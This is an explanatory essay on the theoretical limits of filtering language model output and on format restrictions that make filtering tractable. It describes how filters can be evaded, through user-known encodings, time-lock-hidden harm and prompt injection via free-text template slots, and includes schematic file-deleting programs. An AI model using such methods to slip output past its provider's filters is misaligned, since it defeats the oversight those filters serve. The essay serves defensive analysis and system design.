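# Restrictions That Make Filtering of Language Model Output Tractable

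## Why can no filter judge every output correctly, and what would count as tractable?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models to the public have rules against certain outputs, such as working malware or instructions for making weapons. Many companies enforce some of these rules with an output filter, a mechanism outside the model that passes, blocks or replaces each piece of text before it reaches the user. The filter is often a second, smaller language model trained to recognise forbidden material.

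Such filters let some forbidden text through and block some harmless text. Better training reduces both kinds of error, but results from computability theory and cryptography show that this improvement has limits when the model can write anything. Researchers have therefore proposed restricting the format of the output, the programming languages a model may use, the actions an output can trigger, and who may receive it. A restriction makes filtering easier but the model less useful, and most of the disagreement is about whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

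### What a filter is

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper on the limits of what they call censorship of language models, define a filter as a function on strings. Write Σ for the set of tokens and Σ* for the set of all finite strings of tokens. The provider's rules pick out a permitted set P inside Σ*. The filter is then

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

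where x′ is a safe replacement that itself belongs to P, such as "I am unable to answer".

This demanding definition requires the filter to judge every string correctly. It also treats permissibility as a property of the string alone, so the same text gets the same verdict regardless of who asked for it or what the question was. Glukhov and colleagues exclude mechanisms that read the model's internal activations, arguing that these can only approximate the content of the text and offer no guarantee.

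The rules that define P are either syntactic or semantic. A syntactic rule restricts the form of the string. For example, the output must contain no word from a list of slurs, or it must be one of fifty approved replies. A short program can check such a rule by comparing characters. A semantic rule restricts what the output means or does. For example, the output must not explain how to commit tax fraud, or, if it is a program, it must not be working malware. Providers mostly care about semantic rules, and syntactic rules are poor substitutes for them. A filter that uses a word list misses a misspelt slur that is just as insulting, and it blocks a history essay that quotes the slur.

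### Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. Whether the brackets in a string balance is decidable, because an algorithm can read the string from left to right and keep a count. No algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved this by supposing that an algorithm Halt(P, I) could always correctly determine whether program P stops on input I. Anyone could then write a program that takes a program P, calls Halt(P, P), and loops forever if the answer is "stops" but stops if the answer is "loops". When run on its own code, this program stops exactly when Halt returns "loops". Halt is therefore wrong about this program, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct, so no such algorithm exists.

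Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from stopping to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, where behaviour means the relation between inputs and results. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has such a property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code as text, some of which are easy to check, such as whether a program is under a hundred lines long.

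No filter can correctly judge whether every program is malware. For any harmless program Q and input i, we can write a program W that runs Q on i, discards the result, and then encrypts the user's files for ransom. W does harm exactly when Q stops on i, so a filter that judged every program correctly could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Language models often write programs, and Glukhov and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell which strings are program descriptions. A filter that could decide P exactly could therefore also decide which programs are harmless, so no filter can decide P exactly.

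This result is weaker than it may sound, because it concerns Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real outputs on real machines, whose memory is limited. A program with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself, so in principle one can run it to find out which. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a finite table of verdicts would be an exact filter. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 outputs exactly 1,000 tokens long. Exhaustive checking is therefore possible in principle but infeasible in practice. Antivirus developers have long struggled with malware authors who try to evade detection, and still do, which suggests that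 the practical problem is hard too.

Rice's theorem rules out only an exact filter. It still allows a one-sided filter, which passes only what it can show to be permitted and so blocks some harmless outputs. One-sided filters always exist, since a filter that blocks every program is one. A more useful example passes only programs whose loops run a fixed number of times and that never access files or the network.

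Rice's theorem implies that every one-sided filter for a behavioural rule on general programs blocks infinitely many harmless ones. If such a filter blocked only finitely many harmless programs, putting those programs on a list of exceptions would make the filter exact, which the theorem rules out.

Here is one of them, in outline:

```
n = 2
repeat forever:
    if S(n) > H(n) + exp(H(n)) * log(H(n)):
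        delete the user's files
    n = n + 1
```

S(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and H(n) is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The condition in the third line is false for every n if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's Claude model. The line that deletes the files therefore never runs, and the program only wastes electricity.

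A one-sided filter must still block it unless the filter's makers have built in a proof or a method that can find one. Testing the condition for the first billion values of n would not help, because the next value might be the exception. Once the filter can handle the Riemann hypothesis, someone can substitute another unsolved conjecture.

Few users will want this program, so blocking it does little harm. How much harm a one-sided filter does depends on how many of the blocked programs people need, which Rice's theorem does not cover. Glukhov and colleagues similarly point out that undecidability guarantees that there are programs the filter cannot verify, but not that attackers can reliably find and exploit them.

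### Text that the recipient can decode

The second obstacle arises even when outputs are not programs and their length is limited. Let Σⁿ be the finite set of strings of length at most n, for some fixed n. Let g be an invertible encoding, a rule that gives each string a different encoded form, such as a substitution cipher. Glukhov and colleagues propose that encoding a string should not change whether it is permissible, so if x is forbidden, g(x) is forbidden too, provided the recipient knows how to undo g. This seems reasonable at first, since someone who holds the key can still read a poison recipe written in cipher.

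They also assume that the model is capable enough to compose an answer and output it under any encoding the user describes, and that the user may hold any decoding, with the filter having no information about which. Their theorem is that P must then be either empty or the whole of Σⁿ, meaning that either nothing or everything is permitted.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose P contains some string a and leaves out some string b. Let g be the encoding that swaps a and b and leaves every other string alone. The model could have produced a by composing the forbidden text b and applying g. The user may know how to undo g. By the rule about encodings, a is then forbidden, which contradicts the choice of a. (The published proof swaps two equally large groups of strings in place of two single strings, and the reasoning is the same.)

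The argument depends on the step from "the user may know a way to decode the string" to "the string is forbidden". Suppose a user's decoding turns the sentence "The meeting is on Tuesday" into a page of forbidden instructions. The user must already have that page, or something equivalent to it, in the decoding itself, and the model has supplied only a signal to look it up. The definition treats this as the same offence as writing out the page. By that standard, no postcard could be permitted either, because some recipient might have agreed with the sender that an ordinary greeting stands for something terrible.

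A more usable definition would be based on the probability that a given output carries forbidden content the user did not already have. Glukhov and colleagues partly develop this idea, noting that a real attacker normally does not know the permitted set in advance and so must choose an encoding without reference to it. If the provider allows only a small collection of vetted templates (sentences with marked slots), an encoded forbidden text is extremely unlikely to match one of them. The formal theorem applies to these templates as much as to free text, but the practical danger is much smaller.

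They also state that the theorem does not cover a filter that uses both the user's input and the output. This is a large exception, because users often describe the encoding in the prompt.

The assumption about the model was shaky when the researchers wrote. In their tests GPT-4-turbo, then among the strongest models, could converse in one well-known cipher but lapsed into nonsense in a close variant of it. They expected stronger models, and models that can run code, to come much closer to meeting the assumption, and there is little reason to doubt that today. The part of the result that survives is fairly modest but still important. A string alone does not determine what a particular reader can get out of it, so a filter that receives only the string lacks information it would need.

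### Harm that takes too long to recognise

In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about the case where the filter also sees the prompt and the user and the model share no secret. Both theorems assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to set but that nobody can solve without a long computation.

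The version they use dates from 1996. The setter multiplies two large secret primes p and q to get n, picks a number r, and asks for r^(2^t) mod n, which is the remainder after squaring r t times and dividing by n. The setter can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p−1)(q−1). As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the t squarings one after another, so extra processors do not help.

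The input theorem concerns a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model. For any source of varied, harmless prompts, there exist a model and a second source of prompts such that the second source makes the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. Several conditions come with it:

- The harmless prompts must have high entropy, which is to say there must be very many of them, none too likely. (A source that picks evenly among 2^k prompts has an entropy of k bits.) A service that accepts only a few hundred fixed requests is outside the theorem.
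- The filter must let the harmless prompts through. Otherwise a filter that rejects everything would succeed trivially.
- Harmful prompts must be a small fraction of the strings of their length, so that ordinary users do not hit on them by accident.
- If the model takes t steps per token, the filter's running time must grow more slowly than t^ε, for some constant ε below 1.

The last condition is strict. If ε were one half and the model took a million steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take well under a thousand. A filter that always takes a tenth as many steps as the model fails the condition, because for large t a tenth of t is far more than t^ε. Ball and colleagues argue that the gap is realistic because guard models are small. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, and the models it might guard have many more. But that is a ratio between two sizes, and the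 theorem is about how running times grow, so the ratio supports the general worry more than it shows that the theorem's condition holds.

*Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes from an MIT course taught by one of the theorem's discoverers, explains that the proof takes an honest model and builds a new, malicious one around it. The proof does not show that a given deployed model is open to attack. It also does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although the notes add that such a filter would raise the same question of trust as the model, and that people who trusted the filter could use it in the model's place.

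*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, concedes that the constructed model may look contrived. It argues that contrived weaknesses tend to become real, citing the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which a flaw once considered a theoretical curiosity cost more than 60 million dollars. That is a good reason for caution, but a provider cannot use it to estimate how likely such a failure is.

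The conditions are different for output filters, which receive both the prompt and the answer and may run for longer than the model does. The theorem applies to any prompt and any model whose answers are varied enough. It shows that there exist a second model, about as fast, and a measure of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful, though no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers to the prompt. An efficient filter may still use a great deal of computation, but not enough to break the cryptography. The new measure of harm agrees with the original one on almost all of the first model's ordinary answers, so it is not an absurd standard.

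The theorem relies on a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and working it out may take far more computation than the filter has. Ball and colleagues describe this measure as reflecting an output's long-run effects on the world, and give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the firm away from certain kinds of client. They say that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem doesn't prevent a filter from catching plain instructions for making a bomb, for example, because a competent reader can see that they are harmful. It applies to outputs whose effects emerge only when somebody carries them out, and these may become more common as models take on longer and more technical work.

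The paper also contains the stronger claim that no syntactic filter works in the worst case. This claim does not rule out approved lists, because the output theorem, like the input theorem, applies only when there is enough variety. A model restricted to a few dozen possible answers has too little entropy to meet that condition.

Anyone who can factor n can use the setter's short cut, so the 1996 puzzle is no safer than RSA, a widely used encryption scheme that also depends on the difficulty of factoring. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers have weakened the old 1024-bit keys, while keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. In late November 2026 there were also rumours that a frontier laboratory had found a much faster way to factor, but Newsroom America reports warnings that the evidence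 is scant.

If the rumours proved right, the proofs in their present form would rest on a false assumption. Other time-lock puzzles are based on lattice problems, which are unrelated to factoring, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their argument works with those puzzles. If the assumption failed, we would lose one proof that a fully general filter is impossible, but we would not gain a working filter.

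### Two meanings of "tractable"

Rice's theorem, the encoding theorem and the cryptographic theorems all concern a filter that must correctly judge an enormous and varied set of outputs. Filtering can become tractable if the provider shrinks that set or tolerates errors.

Filtering can be tractable in the sense of an exact check on a smaller set of outputs. The provider chooses a set S inside P for which a quick algorithm decides membership, and blocks everything else. The result is a one-sided filter, which lets through nothing outside S but also blocks all the harmless text that lies in P but not in S. The guarantee means little unless someone has established that S lies inside P, which is feasible for fifty replies that a person can read and much harder for a set defined by a grammar. It also covers only one output at a time, so it does not exclude composition, in which someone combines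 separately permitted outputs into a result that the filter would have blocked.

The other sense of tractable is measured coverage with known error rates. The model can write freely and the filter makes mistakes, but its developers have measured the share of forbidden outputs it passes and the share of harmless outputs it blocks. Both rates are necessary because a filter can easily reduce either one to zero by blocking everything or nothing. Classifiers that judge a response together with its prompt are in this category.

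Gluch and colleagues describe a standard that Shafi Goldwasser and others proposed in 2020, which combines elements of both senses. A classifier may decline to answer, but it must rarely do so on ordinary inputs. On inputs from an adversary, it must, with high probability, either answer correctly or decline. This is achievable when the correct rule belongs to a known family of limited complexity, which is a large assumption about something like harmfulness.

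Error rates also have to be interpreted alongside the base rate of forbidden outputs. Suppose that one output in 10,000 is forbidden, and that a filter catches 95% of forbidden outputs and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million outputs, 100 are forbidden, and the filter stops 95 of them and passes 5. It also blocks about 5,000 harmless outputs, more than fifty for each forbidden one it stops. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the five missed outputs could cause. These error rates also hold only for traffic like that in the test, and someone looking for the filter's mistakes will produce different traffic. To be useful, a measurement has to be reported with who was trying to get past the filter and how hard they tried.

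## What can be checked exactly when outputs come from a list or a fixed format?

To check outputs exactly, a provider has to restrict them to a set simple enough that a short program can test whether an output belongs to it. The options range from a table with one stored answer per question to a grammar that allows infinitely many strings. In each case the program tests membership correctly, but it doesn't determine what an output means. People have to judge that when they design the set, and the looser the set, the less of it they can judge in advance.

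Suppose an email assistant reads incoming mail and tells the user what has arrived. Strangers write most of that mail, and some of them want the assistant to mislead the user.

### Lookup tables and approved replies

The tightest restriction replaces the model with a lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues note that if users may send only approved requests, and the model always gives the same answer to the same request, a provider can store every approved request with its answer and switch the model off, so that nobody can manipulate it. They concede that the table would be far less useful than a model. It would be useless for the email assistant, because nobody can list next week's emails in advance.

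An allowlist is a finite list of approved outputs. The filter blocks any output not on the list but doesn't restrict the input. For example, an email assistant could read any email and then show one of ten approved notices, such as "You have a meeting request" or "You have an invoice reminder". The filter compares the model's output with the ten strings character by character, so the user sees only approved notices, whatever the email contains.

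Bank of America's virtual assistant, Erica, is a very large system of this type, with a library of more than 700 responses (Bank of America, 2025). According to American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, the software matches a client's request to one of these curated answers or workflows, and if nothing fits, it suggests related topics or offers a human. The bank's technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, said it doesn't use a large language model because one would be needlessly expensive for short banking questions and because a bank cannot accept being wrong 2% of the time. Erica's 42 million users are good evidence that a closed list can serve a mass market. Because the bank's stated reasons concern cost and accuracy, Erica is weaker evidence about how well such a list resists attackers.

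The drawback is that the list doesn't cover every question. A version of Erica for corporate clients resolves about 43% of inquiries without staff, although some of the rest would need a person anyway. Advisers at Merrill, the bank's wealth-management arm, have a library of about 10,000 answers, which staff must keep up to date. According to American Banker, Merrill is testing generated answers for complicated matters such as a dead client's account, with a person approving the text. The bank has since added generative AI to EricaAssist, a tool for its own employees, who can catch a mistake before it reaches a client (Bank of America, 2026).

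*Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for exploring civil rights archives in South Carolina. One component returns expert-vetted answers with citations, but only to questions the experts anticipated. The other is a language model that can attempt any question. An exact check can cover only the vetted component. The system is designed to learn when to use each component, based on the benefits and risks of the conversation.

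Closed lists also have a legal advantage in medicine. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a paper on patient-support chatbots in the EU, points out that developers of a chatbot with fixed replies can have every reply clinically validated in advance. A purely rule-based chatbot also falls outside the EU's AI Act, even if it counts as a medical device. If a system retrieves an approved passage and lets a language model paraphrase it, the reply is new text that nobody has validated.

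Even with fixed replies, the choice of reply remains unchecked. A clinician might well approve "Yes, keep taking the tablets", but it is a dangerous answer to a patient who has just described an allergic reaction. A membership check can't catch this because its only input is the reply. Designers can write replies that are safe after any question, for instance by adding "unless you have a rash or swelling", but this makes the replies longer and vaguer.

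### Bits per output

If k outputs are equally available, one output can carry at most log2(k) bits of information. This limit is exactly 10 bits for a list of 1,024 messages. It is about 3.3 bits for the assistant's ten notices, 9.5 for Erica's 700 responses, and 13.3 for Merrill's 10,000 answers.

A free-text field, meaning a slot that accepts any string, allows far more outputs. With the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard, a 300-character field can hold 95^300 different strings, which is roughly 10^593, or about 1,970 bits. A reviewer can check 1,024 messages in about 85 hours at five minutes each, but no number of reviewers could read 10^593 strings.

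A short list therefore lacks the variety that the cryptographic theorems of Ball and colleagues require. Reviewers can also judge the messages on it before launch, and can spend months on a single message if its effects are hard to work out. After launch, the filter only has to compare strings.

Short messages are also too small to hold a time-lock puzzle. At a secure size, the modulus in the 1996 puzzle is 2,048 bits long, while an entry from the list carries ten bits. A free-text field can hold that modulus in 312 characters, so message length no longer prevents the theorems from applying, though any particular filter on the field may still work.

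The encoding theorem of Glukhov and colleagues still formally applies, but each output from the list would carry at most ten bits. Whether someone could gather enough bits through repeated queries is a separate problem.

Bits measure how much information an output can carry, which is only loosely related to harm. A single bit can do damage if it reveals whether a particular person is at home, while a thousand bits of weather data are harmless. A low number of bits is useful mainly because people can then examine every possible output.

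### Templates and the subject slot

An assistant limited to ten bare notices serves the user poorly, since the user wants to know who is asking for a meeting and when. The templates that Glukhov and colleagues propose can supply such details. A template is a sequence in which each item is either an ordinary token or a variable (a slot) that points to content stored elsewhere. Designers could find suitable templates by grouping many past conversations and picking out typical cases.

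The system then works in stages:

1. Before launch, people vet every template and change any that could cause harm.
2. When an email arrives, a language model picks the template that fits best. This is a classification task, so the model writes no text of its own.
3. Ordinary software finds the values for the slots, checks that each is of an approved kind, and inserts them.

Their example is also an email assistant. Its ten summary templates cover meeting requests, project updates, assigned tasks, requests for information, important updates, meeting follow-ups, requests for approval, thank-you notes, invoice reminders and subscription renewals. In slightly adapted form, the first template is:

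[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date] at [Time] about [Subject].

Without its subject slot, the template can produce 200 × 365 × 96 sentences, about 7 million (22.7 bits), if the sender must be one of the user's 200 contacts, the date must fall within the next 365 days and the time must be on a quarter hour. Reviewers don't need to read them all if they can see that the sentence is harmless for every contact, date and time. This depends on the slots not combining to produce new meanings, which the designers have to confirm for each template.

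The assistant can now report that Dana Ruiz wants to meet on 14 March at 10:00, or that an invoice is due on Friday. It cannot report that Dana sounds angry, that the invoice is twice the usual amount, or that the sender's address looks forged. It would have to report a resignation letter as an "important update". It also cannot draft a reply or translate a message. The missing outputs would all be harmless and many would be useful, but a one-sided filter blocks them.

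The approved sentences can also be false or unwelcome. A fraudster's fake invoice will still produce a well-formed reminder, and an email may mislead the model into picking the wrong template. The filter cannot detect either problem, because the resulting sentence is in the permitted set.

Adding the subject slot causes a larger problem. If the software fills it by copying the email's subject line, the sender can put anything there, including a false security warning with a link, and the user would see that text inside a sentence from a trusted assistant. If another language model reads the sentence, the subject line can also carry a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in data that the model follows as if its user had given them. The sender slot has the same weakness if the software copies the name shown in the email, since senders choose that too.

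Glukhov and colleagues say that software should restrict a template's slots to permissible values, and the guarantee from vetting the template depends on that restriction. Their claim that each template can be vetted "regardless of the content associated with variable tokens" is therefore too strong if a slot accepts free text.

Indian phone companies have faced this problem on a national scale, without any language models. Businesses there send commercial text messages from registered templates, with variable parts for details such as links and callback numbers. India's telecoms regulator, TRAI (2025), reported that fraudsters had routinely used untagged variables to insert malicious links and phone numbers into approved templates, and that phone companies could not detect them. In November 2025 it ordered senders to tag every variable with its purpose, so that phone companies can check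 each link or number against an approved list. Senders had 60 days to change their existing templates. According to the order, a 2023 direction had already required such tags, but as a condition for using more than three variables in a template.

The Indian remedy works for links and phone numbers because they can be compared with a list, but no such list exists for email subjects. The assistant's designers could drop the subject slot or replace it with a choice of, say, 50 general topics, which adds only 5.6 bits. They could also show the user the original subject line as a quotation from the sender and keep it away from any other model. That would reduce the danger, but the quoted line would still not have been checked exactly.

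### How constrained decoding enforces a format

A filter that checks a finished output can only block or replace it. Constrained decoding prevents format errors during generation by removing, at each step, the tokens that would break the required format. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) describes constrained decoding as a standard component of the software that runs language models.

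The software first converts the format into a finite automaton. It has a set of states, an alphabet (here the model's tokens), a rule for moving from one state to another on reading a token, a start state and one or more accepting states. A string is valid if reading it leads from the start state to an accepting state. Formats that allow brackets nested to any depth need a parser instead, which also keeps track of the brackets that are still open.

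While the model writes, the software repeats the same steps for every token:

1. From the current state, find the tokens that can still lead to a valid string.
2. Set the probability of all other tokens to zero. This is called masking.
3. Add up the remaining probabilities to get a total Z, and divide each of them by Z so that they sum to 1 again.
4. Sample a token from these new probabilities and move to the next state.

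Suppose the assistant may output only "meeting request", "meeting follow-up" or "invoice reminder", and that each word is one token. For the first token, the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to "Please", 0.30 to "meeting", 0.10 to "invoice" and 0.10 to everything else. Only "meeting" and "invoice" can begin a valid output, so Z, the sum of their probabilities, is 0.40. Dividing each probability by Z gives 0.75 for "meeting" and 0.25 for "invoice".

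If the software samples "meeting", the model might next assign 0.45 to "request", 0.05 to "follow-up" and 0.50 to invalid words. The valid words' total probability, Z, is then 0.50, and dividing by it gives them 0.90 and 0.10. Suppose the software samples "invoice" instead, and the model assigns 0.20 to "reminder", the only valid next word. Dividing by Z, which is now 0.20, raises the probability of "reminder" to 1.

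| Output | Model's own probability | Share among valid outputs | Probability with constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| meeting request | 0.135 | 0.79 | 0.675 |
| meeting follow-up | 0.015 | 0.09 | 0.075 |
| invoice reminder | 0.020 | 0.12 | 0.250 |

Every output is now valid, but "invoice reminder" is about twice as likely as it would be if we let the model write freely and kept only its valid outputs. This happens because masking divides each output's original probability by the product of the Z values along its path, as *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows. That product is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 for the two meeting outputs and 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 for the invoice reminder. Masking therefore favours paths along which it has removed more probability.

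Renormalising also hides cases where none of the listed outputs fits. If the email is a wedding invitation, all three outputs may have tiny probabilities, but the software will scale them up to sum to 1 and report a meeting or an invoice. A list should therefore include an option such as "none of these".

Masking one token at a time relies on the model writing from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, and tokens that are valid separately can form an invalid combination. In Dang and Ermon's example of a two-character number, "1." and ".1" are both valid, but choosing the point in both positions gives the invalid "..". Their algorithm samples all positions jointly from the combinations that a finite automaton accepts, so diffusion models can have the same guarantee for any format that such an automaton can describe.

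### Records with typed fields

Developers mostly use constrained decoding to get records that other software can read. The usual format is JSON, in which each value has a named field, and a schema states which fields the record must have and what type each one is. The email assistant might produce this:

```
{
  "type": "meeting request",
  "sender": "dana@example.com",
  "date": "2027-03-14",
  "subject": "Budget for the spring conference"
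}
```

A schema can require all four fields to be present, the type to be one of ten values and the date to be well formed, and a program can check all of this exactly. The program can't tell from the record alone whether the email proposed that date, or what the subject means. The subject is free text, so a valid record can contain as much varied text as the cryptographic theorems require.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation guarantees that Claude's output will follow the schema, with some exceptions. A refusal takes precedence over the format, output that reaches the length limit may be incomplete, and a value from a list may come back with different capitalization. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* also excepts refusals and incomplete responses, and warns that a record in the right format can still contain mistakes. Developers who rely on the format for security should therefore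 check each finished record again and discard any that fail, which takes very little computation.

The guarantee also covers only Claude's direct output. Anthropic doesn't apply the grammar to Claude's thinking, so anyone who displays or passes on the thinking needs another filter for it. The developer normally chooses the schema, so a malicious developer can ask for free text instead. The format therefore protects the developer's software from malformed data, but it works as a provider's output filter only if the provider makes it compulsory.

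A record with no text fields can still hold a lot of information. OpenAI allows at most 1,000 listed values in a schema, so a single field that takes one value from a list can carry just under 10 bits. But a schema may have up to 5,000 fields. If they were all true-or-false fields, one record could carry 5,000 bits, which is more than two free-text fields of 300 characters each.

A list can also spell out any message, even if each item is a single letter, because Anthropic's feature cannot limit how many items a list contains. Nor can it set a maximum for a number or for the length of a string, although developers can restrict some strings with a pattern, such as exactly four digits. The types of the fields don't determine how many records are possible, so developers have to count the possibilities for the whole record to find out whether people can review them all.

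### Grammars

A grammar is a set of rules for building strings from parts, and it is the loosest of these formats because the rules can apply to their own results. For example, a grammar for searching the user's mail might define a query as either a condition, such as a sender or a date, or two queries joined by "and" or "or". This allows infinitely many queries, so an output can carry any number of bits unless the designers limit its length. A parser can still decide whether any given string is a valid query.

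Designers can also prove some facts about all the strings at once. If a finite automaton can recognise violations of a rule, such as "no web address outside the company's own domain", an algorithm can determine whether the grammar allows any string that breaks the rule. However, no algorithm can decide, for every pair of grammars of this type, whether one allows only strings that the other also allows.

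What a valid string can do depends on the language the grammar describes. The search language has no words for deleting or sending mail, so if the search software works correctly, every valid query only reads the mailbox. Python is a general programming language, so its grammar accepts any program with correct syntax, including malware, and Rice's theorem rules out an exact filter for telling malware from harmless programs.

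## Can a model's programs be limited to ones whose behaviour can be checked?

Rice's theorem applies to general-purpose languages such as Python. A filter may be able to decide exactly what each program does if the programs are written in a weaker language, which cannot express some programs. A provider could let a model write programs only in such a language and use a parser to confirm that each program belongs to it.

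### What the language must leave out

The first thing to remove is the loop that may run forever. If every loop has a fixed number of repetitions before it starts, every program stops, and the halting problem disappears. Some questions about behaviour remain undecidable, though. Take any program Q and write a new program that receives a whole number n:

```
given n:
    run Q for n steps
    if Q has stopped by then:
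        delete the user's files
```

This program always stops, because n steps take a limited time. But it deletes the files for some n if and only if Q eventually stops. A filter that could decide whether any given program of this kind is harmless would therefore solve the halting problem.

The program is hard to check because n can be arbitrarily large. If n has at most 16 bits, the filter can run the program on all 65,536 values and observe its behaviour. The language therefore has to limit the size of the data as well as the running time.

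*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system's alignment and other properties become decidable if the system always halts. It calls a system aligned if a "judge function", a program that returns true or false, approves its output for every input. The file-deleting program is a counterexample to the general claim that halting is enough. The paper's own procedure also assumes that inputs have a fixed length of L bits, and it tries all 2^L of them. The result is correct under this extra assumption, because the number of inputs to check is then finite.

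Melo and colleagues concede that the check may be intractable, and give 2^80 as an example of a tractable scale. One machine running a billion checks a second would need about 38 million years to complete 2^80 checks. Their more practical proposal is to run the judge on each output and replace any output that fails with an approved reply. This is the same filter that Glukhov and colleagues define. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty, and that a decidable system may still be misaligned.

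The limit on size also has to be a specific number, because requiring only that hardware be finite sets no maximum size. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AI system infallibly, completely and tractably over all finite hardware configurations.

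### Checking every input

Loop-free code over data of a fixed size is the simplest case to check. A binary search of a sorted table, for example, repeatedly uses such code to compute the position halfway between two others, a and b. If the result falls outside the range from a to b, the program might read memory it is not allowed to access.

Suppose a model writes a function that computes the halfway position between a and b as (a + b) / 2, rounded down, using 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255. A computer can try all 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of inputs in a fraction of a second. The result falls outside the range from a to b for 32,640 pairs, because a sum above 255 does not fit in eight bits and starts again from 0. With a = 100 and b = 200, the sum becomes 44 instead of 300, and the function returns 22. If the function instead adds half the difference to the smaller number, all 65,536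 pairs pass, which proves that it is safe.

With 64-bit numbers there are 2^128 pairs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. The filter can instead give a solver a formula that is true when a and b produce a position outside the range. The solver handles the bits symbolically, which lets it rule out huge groups of pairs at once. It either finds a pair that makes the formula true, which reveals a bug, or proves that no such pair exists.

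Solvers don't always finish in a reasonable time. In *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers*, Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2021) used a solver to check arithmetic routines in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It proved the 64-bit versions of addition, subtraction and the bitwise operations correct in a few seconds. For multiplication, it succeeded quickly at 8 bits but had not finished after 24 hours at 16 bits. They then designed a new multiplication routine and proved it correct by hand for every width. According to *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026), Linux used that routine until version 6.18, which replaced it with another.

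### Programs that Linux checks before running

Those arithmetic routines belong to the verifier for eBPF, a system that lets users add small programs to the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. The programs run with the kernel's privileges, so a mistake in one could crash the machine or leak secrets. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, a program must stop within a reasonable time, must not read arbitrary or uninitialised memory and must not deadlock.

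The verifier follows the possible paths through a program without running it, and records the range of values each register (a storage slot in the processor) could hold. If a register holds a number from 10 to 30 and the program tests whether it exceeds 20, the verifier follows one path with 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30. It rejects the program if any path might break a rule. Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* explains that, to save work, the verifier stops following a path once it reaches a state covered by an earlier, accepted state.

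The verifier inspects at most a million instructions, and each pass through a loop counts towards the total. Before Linux 5.3 it rejected every program with a loop.

This is a one-sided filter, and it blocks programs that people want. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte space. The first record takes up u bytes and the second takes up at most 800 − u, so the two always fit. But the verifier tracks the start and the length of the second record separately. Each could be anything from 0 to 800, so the verifier calculates that the record might end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program. Developers can't easily predict such rejections. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* says that the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it.

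The verifier's code can also have flaws. Vishwanathan and colleagues cite more than a dozen earlier reports of them, and a flaw that makes the verifier accept a malicious program can give that program's author control of kernel memory.

### A language that allows exact answers

Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services, avoids wrongful rejections by letting programs do much less. Developers use it to write rules about who may do what in an application. A Cedar policy cannot change data or run a general loop, and it always ends in a decision to allow or deny a request. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes how software translates policies into formulas that a solver can always decide. The translation is exact, so the solver misses no violations and raises no false alarms. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average in the paper's tests.

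In one example, a developer rewrites a rule that stops interns from creating to-do lists. The solver finds a request that the old rules allow and the new ones deny, because the new rule also stops interns from seeing which lists they own. If a language model wrote the policies, a provider could use the same method to enforce a semantic rule exactly, such as "nobody outside the team can read these lists".

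Cutler and colleagues say that expressive power is in tension with speed, safety and ease of analysis. Cedar can give up most of that power because access decisions need little of it, but few of the programs that people ask language models to write are access policies.

Len Sassaman, Sergey Bratus and colleagues made a related argument about data formats in the early 2010s, under the name language-theoretic security. Any software that accepts input has to recognise which inputs are valid. If the format is so complicated that no algorithm can do this for every input, the software will inevitably make mistakes, and someone can craft an input that makes it do things its developers never intended. Sassaman and colleagues therefore recommend formats that a finite automaton or a simple parser can recognise, and software that checks the whole input before acting on any of it.

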